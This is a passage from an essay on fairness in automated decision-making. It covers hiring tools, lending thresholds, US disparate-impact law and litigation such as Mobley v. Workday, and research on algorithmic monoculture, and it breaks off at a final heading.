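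A capable woman whom the random tool rejects had the same one-in-five chance as every other applicant, so whether she has a comparative complaint depends on whether being capable gives her a stronger claim to the job. If it does, Broome's formula entitled her to better odds than an unsuitable applicant. Her non-comparative complaint, that the employer judged her on grounds unrelated to the work, seems more straightforward, but it is also disputed. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021) that arbitrariness matters morally only in special circumstances, such as when one algorithm shuts the same person out of many places. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue instead, in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, that anyone making a decision with high enough stakes needs good reasons for how they make it, out of respect for the people affected.

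Most of what is wrong with the random tool seems to be the pretence that it assesses applicants. If the employer instead checked everyone for the minimum qualifications and then openly drew names, the odds for qualified applicants might be no better, but nobody would spend an evening popping balloons for a test or go home believing that an expert system had found a flaw in their personality.

Now suppose that another employer's video tool predicts performance accurately, and equally well for men and women. Applicants still find it demeaning to talk to a camera for half an hour while guessing what the software rewards. The tool meets the conditions of equal treatment and sound grounds, so any unfairness must be a failure of respect. Narayanan thinks the main harm of automated hiring, even where the tools produce no group disparities, is that candidates' prospects depend on their ability to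 "perform for a robot". This complaint is non-comparative, because every candidate has to do it. He adds that employers use such screening mostly for retail and call-centre workers, and rarely for the psychologists and software engineers who build it. An audit of a single tool would miss this difference.

The second tool's accuracy matters because it gives the employer a reason to put people through the interview, which the random tool does not. But accuracy doesn't settle whether the interview is respectful. The applicants' feelings don't settle it either, since one person may take offence at a decent written test and another may not notice contempt.

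### Whether anyone can judge an individual

A more basic objection, which applies even to an accurate tool, is that a person should get a judgement about herself, not an inference from statistics about other people. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) calls the underlying idea, that people deserve to be assessed case by case, individualised justice.

1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes her a judgement based on facts about her.
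2. A statistical score is an inference from what happened to other people with similar records.
3. A decision that rests on the score alone therefore rests on facts about other people.
4. A human being who looks at her whole situation can judge her on facts about her.
5. So an organisation that decides by score alone denies her something it owes her.

The argument is wrong about human beings, who also generalise from other people. A loan officer who meets an applicant and decides that she seems reliable is drawing on memories of other people who seemed reliable. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate this with a car insurance example that follows the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. An insurer charges a skilled driver more because she has a red sports car, a type that crashes often. She demands to be assessed as an individual, so the insurer installs a black box that records how she drives.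 But the insurer can only learn about her risk from the recording by comparing it with other drivers' recordings and accidents, so it is still generalising, though from a better-matched set of people.

Her remaining complaint is that the insurer ignored relevant information, which is a failure of sound grounds. It is hard to say how much information an organisation has to seek, because collecting it costs money and intrudes on privacy. The insurer and the driver may also weigh these drawbacks differently, and the three authors see no obvious reason why only the insurer's judgement should count. They do identify one real advantage of human review, which is that a caseworker with some discretion can respond to a fact that a form's designers did not anticipate. For example, an automated system for allocating caregivers had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had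 none because the person was an amputee.

More information won't remove all the uncertainty. Some people reoffend on impulse when an opportunity turns up, and no one could predict that from a file. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) therefore treats tailoring a rule to the individual as only the first component of the right it proposes.

Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, accepts that everyone generalises but objects to prediction itself. He starts from John Rawls's idea that a fair society treats its members as free, meaning able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Using an algorithm to give a defendant a 75% chance of fleeing treats her as something predictable, which Schultz thinks is incompatible with treating her as free. But people constantly predict each other without insult. Someone who relies on a friend to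 keep a promise is making a prediction, and also credits the friend with having chosen to be reliable. Schultz's argument is more convincing against a court whose only reason for detaining someone is the algorithm's estimate, and he allows that a person with independent reasons might still treat the defendant as free.

### Accounts built on respect

Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Weapons of moral construction?*, base fairness as a whole on respect. They divide fairness into three components: fair equality of opportunity, an equal right to justification, and fair equality of relationship. All three come from the need to respect people both as persons and as particular individuals. Someone applying this account to the accurate video tool might ask whether an applicant without a quiet room at home had a fair opportunity, whether the employer owes her reasons for the result, and whether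 a firm that interviews its engineers in person but screens its call-centre staff by machine treats the staff as inferiors.

These are good questions, and none of them can be answered with error rates. But a definition that includes opportunity, reasons and relationships covers so much of what institutions owe people that a verdict of "unfair" no longer shows what went wrong. The components can also conflict. A lender might switch to a simpler model that it can justify to every applicant, but then wrongly refuse more people who would have repaid, because the simpler model is less accurate. The lender could not use the definition to decide what to do without some way to rank the components.

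In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka makes a narrower argument about decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. She argues that when such a decision could change someone's life, that person deserves *recognition respect*, which means taking seriously that they are a person when deciding how to act. The decision-maker must therefore understand what is at stake for that particular life and take responsibility for the choice, which she calls bearing the moral weight. She argues that an AI system can't do this, so handing it the decision degrades the person's dignity even if human experts would agree with every result. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should settle which ones.

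One objection is that the human alternative is often much worse than the one Susienka describes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that machine learning mostly replaces bureaucracies, which can be as capricious and inscrutable as individuals and "far more dehumanizing". A judge who gives each bail case two minutes isn't bearing much weight. A tool may also be more accurate than judges. Suppose judges would wrongly detain 100 of 1,000 defendants and a tool would wrongly detain 60. Insisting on judges would mean 40 more wrongful detentions, and many defendants would presumably give up some recognition for a better chance of going home. Susienka identifies a real loss but doesn't show that it outweighs those 40 detentions. The argument also applies less clearly to the call-centre applicant, to whom the employer has no prior duty of care.

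### What people say is fair

*The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) examines how people judge the fairness of automated decisions. It uses the July 2021 wave of the German Internet Panel, an online survey with a probability-based sample. Respondents read short descriptions of hypothetical automated decisions in several settings, rated their fairness and explained the ratings in their own words. Szafran and Bach analysed 3,697 of these explanations and drew 23 categories from them instead of starting with a theory. They grouped the categories under four themes: human elements in decision-making, shortcomings of the data, the social impact of AI, and properties of AI.

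The study's strength is its open-ended question, which let respondents raise concerns that no fairness metric covers. The theme of data shortcomings fits the condition of sound grounds, and the theme of human elements overlaps with the condition of respect. But a list of categories doesn't show which concerns should count most. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and opinions may have changed since 2021 as more people have used AI themselves.

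Surveys have given mixed results on whether people or machines decide more fairly. Szafran and Bach cite a 2022 review of 58 papers, by Starke and colleagues, that found no clear pattern. In one study they describe, Bankins and colleagues asked 446 North Americans to imagine their employer choosing staff for a training course, and respondents generally felt more respected when a human manager was involved. In another, Helberger and colleagues asked 958 Dutch adults whether a human or an AI would decide more fairly, and respondents generally favoured the AI. These results may be compatible, because a person can expect a machine to be more even-handed and still feel slighted by it. A survey that asks only about "fairness" could therefore conflate equal treatment with respect.

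Perceptions are most useful as evidence about respect. Whether a practice is insulting depends partly on shared conventions, as with gestures and forms of address, so it matters if most applicants find a video interview insulting. Perceptions are much weaker evidence about equal treatment and sound grounds, because an applicant usually sees only the decision about her and has a stake in the outcome. If the random hiring tool had a friendly interface and sent polite rejections, applicants might well rate it as fair, and none could tell from their own experience that its scores were random.

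## Fairness and the organisation that makes the decision

An employer wrongs its applicants if it screens them with a hiring tool that gives random results. If the vendor sold the tool as a genuine test, the vendor has also wronged the employer. An implementer therefore has duties to treat others fairly and some claims to fair treatment itself. It owes decision subjects the equal treatment, sound grounds and respect already described. Its own claims are harder to identify, because organisations tend to confuse unfairness with cost. A lender may call it unfair that a regulator wants it to approve more people, when it means only that it would lose money.

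### The lender's threshold

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, derive the rule that earns a lender the most in the long run. Let *p* be the applicant's probability of repaying, *G* the lender's gain if she repays, *L* its loss if she defaults, and *R* what it could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending brings in *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and refusing brings in *R*. The lender should therefore lend when

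*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *R*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L* + *R*, so the lender should lend when

*p* > (*L* + *R*)/(*G* + *L*)

The lender in the running example gains 10 if a loan is repaid, loses 40 if it isn't, and has no other use for its money, so its threshold is 40/(10 + 40), or 80%. A loan to the woman with the 75% score has an expected loss of 10 − 7.5, or 2.5. If the lender approved 100 people like her, it would earn 750 from the 75 who repaid and lose 1,000 on the 25 who didn't, an average loss of 2.5 per loan.

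| Change to the example | Threshold | The woman with 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Refused |
| A default costs 30 | 75% | Makes no difference to the lender |
| A default costs 20 | 66.7% | Granted |
| A repayment earns 15 | 72.7% | Granted |
| The money could earn 2 elsewhere | 84% | Refused |

The woman is the same in every row. She might get the loan by offering security, which would cut the lender's loss, or by paying more interest, as long as the higher payments didn't make her more likely to default.

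Gupta and colleagues give a more general formula that also includes the costs and benefits of refusing people. If refusing someone who would have repaid costs the lender 5 in future business, the threshold falls to 40/(10 + 5 + 40), or 72.7%. The result would be the same if the 5 were harm to the applicant that the lender had decided to count. The 80% threshold leaves out that harm, so on Long's account even perfectly calibrated scores wouldn't make it fair to her. Counting her interests doesn't always help her, though. If the lender also counted a cost to her of 10 from defaulting, the threshold would rise to 50/65, or 77%, and the lender would refuse her again.

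### Whether the lender has a claim to its threshold

Gupta and colleagues treat the decision-maker's gain as performance and use "fairness" only for how decision subjects fare. On that view, 80% is just what the lender wants, but arguably more is at stake.

One reason is that organisations act under mandates. A bank's managers lend other people's money, and a manager who knowingly makes loans at an expected loss is being generous at the expense of investors who didn't agree to it. Organisations also have legitimate expectations, because they plan around published rules. For example, American credit law lets creditors set up special programmes for disadvantaged groups, but according to the National Consumer Law Center, a rule that took effect in July 2026 practically ended this option for profit-making lenders. It would be unfair for a regulator to punish a lender for loans it made under such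 a programme while the programme was legal, though the change in the law doesn't by itself wrong the lender.

The lender can also object to gaming, as when an applicant hides her debts to get a better score. Finally, it can object if a regulator makes it alone absorb losses caused by wrongs that many others committed, as when one group repays less often because governments and employers kept its members poor for generations.

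One objection is that a lender has no claim, in Broome's sense, to its profit. Nobody owes it that money, and a reliable borrower who goes to a rival does not wrong it. Another is that the threshold moves for reasons unrelated to fairness. In the last row of the table, it rises to 84% because the lender has found another investment, and it would be odd if a rise in bond yields changed what was fair to the applicant. A defender could correctly reply that people's duties often depend on how burdensome they are to fulfil.

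That reply doesn't help with a restaurant whose customers spend less when a black waiter serves them. A model that accurately predicted sales would give black applicants lower scores, and a restaurant following the profit-maximising rule would reject them. If that rule were a standard of fairness, hiring them would be unfair to the restaurant, which is absurd.

The restaurant example shows that the lender has no claim to a profit-maximising threshold, but it leaves most of the lender's other claims intact. Applicants shouldn't deceive the restaurant either, and regulators shouldn't punish it for following last year's rules. The argument from mandates is weaker, since shareholders can't authorise a manager to do what would be wrong if they did it themselves. So implementers have a narrow standard of fairness, which consists of limits on what others may demand of them. The 80% threshold is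 only an interest of the lender's, but it still matters to everyone else because a lender that loses money on its loans will eventually stop lending.

### Firms and public bodies

The argument from mandates is stronger for a public body, because a legislature has told it what to do, but its mandate also covers the people it decides about. Suppose a benefits agency can investigate a claim for 100 and recovers 1,000 whenever it finds fraud. If it considers only its own budget, it should investigate anyone with more than a 10% chance of having committed fraud, and about nine in ten of the people just above that threshold would be innocent. Now suppose an investigation costs an innocent claimant 400 in delayed payments and lost time. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the agency should then investigate only when 1,000*p* − 100 − 400(1 − *p*) is above zero, or when *p* is above about 36%.

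A firm can argue that it may give its owners' money more weight than a stranger's inconvenience. The agency can't, because the claimant is one of the people it exists to serve. The law entitles an eligible person to the money, so the agency can't refuse her on the grounds that paying her is a bad bargain. She usually can't go to a competing agency, whereas a refused borrower can at least try another lender.

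Public bodies have their own interests, such as avoiding blame and keeping within budget. If a legislature orders an agency to review every case by hand without giving it the staff to do so, the agency can fairly complain about the legislature, but it has no right to be less careful with claimants.

### Amazon's delivery areas

In 2016, Bloomberg reported that Amazon's free same-day delivery for Prime subscribers left out many mostly black neighbourhoods in American cities. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live somewhere with the service. In Boston, Amazon excluded the largely black district of Roxbury but served all the surrounding districts. Amazon said that it had not used race and had chosen areas based on factors such as the number of Prime subscribers and the distance to a warehouse. It extended the service to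 Roxbury soon after the report.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan remark in their textbook that a system favouring postcodes that end in an odd digit would not have caused the same outcry. The delivery map was objectionable because it added to the disadvantages that black neighbourhoods already had. But Amazon didn't segregate American cities, so how much of the damage did it have to repair?

Amazon may have caused part of the pattern itself. People have less reason to join Prime where it offers less, so a company that selects areas by counting members can mistake the effects of its earlier choices for a lack of demand. Amazon can't blame that part on injustice by others. The cost of repair also matters, and serving Roxbury was presumably cheap because Amazon already delivered to the districts around it.

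A firm's duty is harder to settle when fixing a disparity is expensive. Suppose that serving a remote neighbourhood would lose 400,000 a year, and that four retailers of similar size deliver in the city. A fair share might be 100,000 each, but Amazon can't provide a quarter of a delivery service, and if it pays the full 400,000, its rivals gain an advantage. A law binding all four retailers, or a public subsidy, would solve this. Until then, a firm can reasonably decline to carry the whole cost of other people's wrongs, but this doesn't excuse it from fixing a disparity that it caused or could fix cheaply. The residents' claim would be stronger if the service were credit or medicine instead of fast parcels.

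### Who builds the prediction and who decides

Amazon chose its own delivery areas, but many implementers rely on a model that another company or department built. Scantamburlo and colleagues separate the *prediction-modeller*, who estimates the unknown outcome, from the *decision-maker*, who acts on the estimate. They argue that a model by itself is neither fair nor unfair, because a prediction affects nobody until someone uses it. The same model can lead to fair decisions with one threshold and unfair decisions with another.

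The decision-maker is therefore responsible for the decisions. It must choose which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use and how much profit to give up to be fairer. The modeller usually doesn't know the setting well enough to make these choices, but the decision-maker needs certain information from the modeller to make them well. The table lists the minimum that each must provide.

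| The decision-maker's aim | What it gives the modeller | What the modeller gives back |
|---|---|---|
| To maximise its gain | The outcome to predict | The model, its performance, and a way to turn scores into probabilities |
| To do so within a fairness constraint | The outcome and the groups to compare | The model, its performance, a way to turn scores into probabilities for each group, and the spread of probabilities in each group |

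Probabilities matter because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which threshold was used. Suppose a vendor labelled everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying as a good risk. The lender in the running example would then approve people on whom it expected to lose almost 15 each, and it couldn't correct the mistake without seeing the probabilities.

To work out what a fairness constraint would cost, a lender needs to know the spread of repayment probabilities in each group. If it wants to approve equal shares of men and women, for example, it has to know how many of each have a 70% chance of repaying, how many have 75%, and so on. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite proofs that the most profitable way to meet several common constraints is to set a different threshold for each group. If the constraint is instead equal predictive value, and the required rate of repayment among approved borrowers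 is lower than one group's overall rate, the most profitable rule approves that group's *least* promising applicants. A lender that checked only whether the predictive values matched would miss this.

The division of duties works best when the decision-maker commissions the model. A company that buys a finished product usually had no say in what the model predicts, and it may employ nobody who can interpret the spread of probabilities. A prediction can also become a decision in practice. If software ranks 500 applications and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 480 applicants, though the vendor can still say that the recruiter made every decision.

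### Business necessity and the other models

American discrimination law provides a test for part of the implementer's standard. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means disproportionately harming a protected group through a policy that looks neutral but lacks adequate justification. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, a disparate-impact case has three steps.

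1. The claimant shows that a particular practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with *business necessity*.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's need and that the employer refuses to adopt.

An employer can therefore rely on its own needs, but it has to prove them. A restaurant that rejected black waiters because of its customers' prejudice would be treating them differently because of their race, and business necessity is not a defence to that. The test has a gap, because the random hiring tool has no disparate impact by sex, so a claimant would never reach the step where the employer must show that the tool measures anything.

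The third step matters more for machine learning because developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Suppose the lender from the first example has 600 applicants from group A, of whom 500 would repay, and 400 from group B, of whom 300 would repay. The lender can choose between two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers refused, group A | 30 | 60 |
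| Good payers refused, group B | 70 | 40 |
| Defaulters approved, each group | 25 | 25 |
| Share approved, group A | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Share approved, group B | 63.8% | 71.3% |
| Lender's profit | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Both models wrongly refuse 100 good payers and approve 50 defaulters, so the lender earns 700 × 10 − 50 × 40 either way. Group B's approval rate is 77% of group A's with Model 1 and 92% with Model 2. Under a rule of thumb in employment law, anything below 80% is a warning sign, so an employer with selection rates like Model 1's could expect to be questioned about them. The lender can justify some disparity by its need to avoid defaults, but it can't justify the additional disparity from Model 1, because switching to Model 2 would make a great difference to group B without reducing the lender's profit. However, thirty members of group A would lose by the switch, and they could reasonably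 ask the lender to justify it.

Real alternatives are rarely so convenient. Two models that perform equally well on old records may perform differently on new applicants, and a fairer model may slightly reduce the lender's profit, so someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. Someone also has to look for the alternatives. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that the law should require companies in areas such as lending and hiring to make a reasonable search. A refused applicant can hardly do this herself, because she doesn't have the lender's data or model.

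New Jersey went further in a rule it adopted in December 2025. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's objections. The association says the rule reverses the federal approach in housing and home lending by making the business prove that there was no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. It also says that claimants can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and needn't show that a disparity is large. It argues that lenders' surest protection would be to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids and which it says would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled on the suit as of September 2026.

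The association's argument is strongest against separate thresholds for each group, the solution that the technical proofs favour. It is weaker against a switch to Model 2, which could apply a single threshold to everyone without using anyone's race. But the lender would be choosing Model 2 because of its effect on group B, and people disagree about whether that is a race-conscious decision. The objection to unclear or costly rules is a separate claim of fairness to implementers. The association has more than 2,000 member companies and says that every member lending in New Jersey must now pay to check its practices for uneven results.

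### US disparate-impact rules in late 2026

The federal government has been moving the other way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination, announced a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes that the CFPB had never taken this position in the Act's nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

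The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to a press release from their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A spring 2026 analysis on Mondaq warned lenders not to abandon disparate-impact testing, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still imposed liability. A lender's legal duties may therefore depend on whether it offers mortgages or car loans, and on where its borrowers live.

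The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the main federal agency overseeing hiring. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted in October to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Neither step changes Title VII itself, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue without the agency's help, but employers will have less official advice on how to comply.

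### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring is against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* allowed much of his case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to its software the task of recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin also found that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended to discriminate, and the case has since depended largely on disparate impact.

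In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim under the federal age discrimination law, and more than 15,000 did. In March 2026, she held that this law protects job applicants as well as employees. According to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026), she also allowed claims under California law in June, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools there. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims. These rulings decided which claims could go forward, and no court has found that the software discriminates.

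On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify nationwide classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that for most people in the collective there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence. It would be informative if it covered rejection rates by age.

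Workday's defence resembles the division between modeller and decision-maker, but under Scantamburlo and colleagues' scheme the modeller still has to tell its customers how the model performs for each group they ask about. Outsiders have had trouble getting that information. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. In May, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs, because its lawyers had curated the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A vendor can therefore test its product for bias, as it should, without letting rejected applicants see the results. Lin will hear Workday's two requests on 9 March 2027.

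## Fairness to society as a whole

Derek Mobley is complaining about more than a hundred rejections, but each employer can answer only for its own. Even if every employer gave him equal treatment, sound grounds and respect, it might still matter that one company's software stood between him and all those jobs. A standard of fairness to society applies to the pattern that many decisions form together. It covers whether the same people keep losing, whether the pattern worsens disadvantages that were already unjust, and whom it harms besides the decision subjects.

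Treating every decision subject fairly is enough for fairness to society only if fair individual decisions always produce a fair overall pattern, and if decision subjects are the only people with anything at stake. A sceptic could argue that society needs no standard of its own because it consists of people, and the pattern of decisions wrongs nobody if every subject gets what she is owed. That argument depends on both conditions.

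### Ten lenders and one applicant

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of sound applicants, meaning people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same sound applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, they refuse the same people, and the chance is one in five. The table shows the results for 1,000 sound applicants who each apply to all ten lenders.

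| | Sound applicants each lender refuses | Sound applicants all ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models with independent mistakes | 200 | Almost certainly none |
| Ten models that all misread the same 100 people | 200 | 100 |
| One shared model | 200 | 200 |

In the middle row, every lender has its own model, but all the lenders wrongly refuse the same 100 people, perhaps recent immigrants with almost no credit record. Each lender also independently refuses 100 of the other 900. Buying from different vendors may therefore not solve the problem. An auditor who checked the lenders one at a time wouldn't notice it, because the error rate is the same in all three rows.

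Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem here is the scale of the exclusion. They call a lender's refusal arbitrary when its method serves its own aims badly. An applicant who objects to a single arbitrary refusal implies that the lender owes her a duty to pursue its own interests well, and they see no reason to think it does. But when the same method shuts her out of a whole sector, she loses a large share of her opportunities, and a harm of that size needs a justification, which is missing if the method is arbitrary. An accurate method has at least something in its favour, though Creel and Hellman find the exclusion troubling even then. Their remedies aim to make decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, rather than to make each lender more rational.

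This is still the applicant's own complaint, as the sceptic might say, but she has nobody to take it to. Each lender can say that some mistakes are unavoidable and that she is free to try elsewhere. That is a reasonable excuse when only one lender makes the mistake. When all ten share a model, trying elsewhere doesn't help her because the other lenders repeat the mistake, and no single lender is responsible for that.

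### Whether shared models shut out more people

Researchers call the use of one algorithm across a whole field *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that it doesn't necessarily exclude more people than using a variety of algorithms would. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms with one vacancy each. If the firms share a ranking, one hires the top candidate and the other hires the runner-up. If they use separate rankings, two candidates still get jobs and one doesn't. When the rankings are random, each candidate also has the same one-third chance of missing out, in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings or 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones.

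Hedden and Raghavan concede that a shared model excludes more people than separate algorithms would if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score. But they point out that the separate algorithms would then be creating extra jobs, which there is no reason to expect in practice. They argue that the same reasoning applies to lending, since creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

The extension is less convincing than the original. An employer with one vacancy has no reason to hire two people, but the lender in the running example expects to profit from every applicant above its 80% threshold, so if it finds more of them, it has a reason to raise more money. In the table, nearly all 1,000 sound applicants get a loan somewhere when mistakes are independent, but only 800 do under the shared model. Some of that gap would probably remain in a real credit market.

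In hiring, how many people miss out matters less than whether the same people always do. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm makes this problem worse, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and each hires only its first choice, B gets no job. B still gets no job if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

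They take more seriously the worry that if every firm rejects a candidate, no firm learns how well that person would have done. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information hired better people over time than firms sharing one algorithm of similar quality, and left fewer candidates misjudged at the end. Firms sharing an algorithm that pooled all their information hired better people still, but it is unclear whether anyone could build such an algorithm in practice. The same problem arises in lending, where a creditworthy applicant whom every lender refuses never gets the chance to show that the model was wrong.

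### Measurements of shared rejection

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a measure of how much a set of systems concentrates its failures on the same people. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For the ten lenders with one model, the ratio is nearly two million. Real systems are less extreme, but their mistakes also cluster. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial machine-learning services and found that when the most accurate one failed a user, the probability that all of them failed that user rose by 37%, compared with about 16% when the least accurate one failed. People whom the best system fails therefore have few alternatives.

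The best evidence on hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the company's models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat this as rejection because a position drew about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at those that were not recommended.

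Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% would have been. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected from all ten. At every number of applications, the observed rate was also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which allows for some positions being harder to get than others.

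Very few of these applicants were screened by the same model at two employers. But pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance, and for most of a year applicants could do nothing to improve it. That weakens Hedden and Raghavan's assurance that a decent algorithm responds to change. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But when applicants kept to jobs connected to the ones they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

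The pymetrics records show that the same people were rejected repeatedly, but not how many of them deserved better. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, and ten excellent recruiters working separately would also tend to turn down the same weak candidates. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead recruiters to agree.

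*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which firms use language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviews the top quarter. With ten firms, about 6% of applicants would get no interview if the rankings were unrelated, compared with 75% if all ten firms used one model, because every firm would interview the same people. Somewhat more applicants missed out when firms used different models from the same company, or all used the latest models, than when firms picked models at random. These differences were small compared with the effect of every firm using the same model. The simulation doesn't account for how well applicants suit the job or for the fact that each can accept only one, so it measures access to interviews, not to work.

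### Fair patterns with uneven parts

Decisions can form a fair pattern overall without every system following the same fairness rule. In a city with 1,000 unemployed men and 1,000 unemployed women, for example, a training programme for laid-off dockworkers might admit 180 men and 20 women, while another, for people returning to work after caring for relatives, admits 20 men and 180 women. Neither programme comes close to demographic parity, but together they admit 200 men and 200 women. Forcing each to admit equal numbers would make both less effective without making the city any fairer.

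Fairness to society requires more than a balanced total. Across all the pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio that would not normally prompt an investigation under American employment guidelines. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% had a disparity against black applicants large enough to prompt one, and those positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications. The researchers compare this to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could also produce equal totals. The training programmes are different because each could give the people it turns away a reason for its rule.

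The same difficulty affects attempts to build John Rawls's theory of justice into algorithms. Rawls's *difference principle* allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Some computer scientists apply this to a single model by choosing the option under which the worst-off group does best. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, objects that a system can violate the principle as a whole even when each of its parts satisfies it.

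In this invented example, a city's housing and training services each choose between an even and an uneven policy. The numbers are the benefits to two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, even | 3 | 3 |
| Housing, uneven | 2 | 8 |
| Training, even | 3 | 3 |
| Training, uneven | 8 | 2 |
| Both services even | 6 | 6 |
| Both services uneven | 10 | 10 |

Each service follows the rule and picks the even policy, because it gives the worst-off group 3 instead of 2. Both groups end up with 6 when they could have had 10. Requiring each service to provide strictly equal benefits would at least guarantee equal totals, but it would be just as wasteful.

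Rawls never meant the difference principle for separate decisions. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, says his idea of fairness concerns the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, courts, property law, economy and families. Some algorithms arguably belong to the basic structure too, such as a national system that set everyone's taxes and benefits, but even that system's effects would depend on wages, rents and other algorithms. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, also concludes that applying the principle locally can't ensure fairness across society. A government can still use the principle to judge society as a whole, but a lender can't meet that standard just by building the principle into its own model.

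### Accurate predictions in an unjust society

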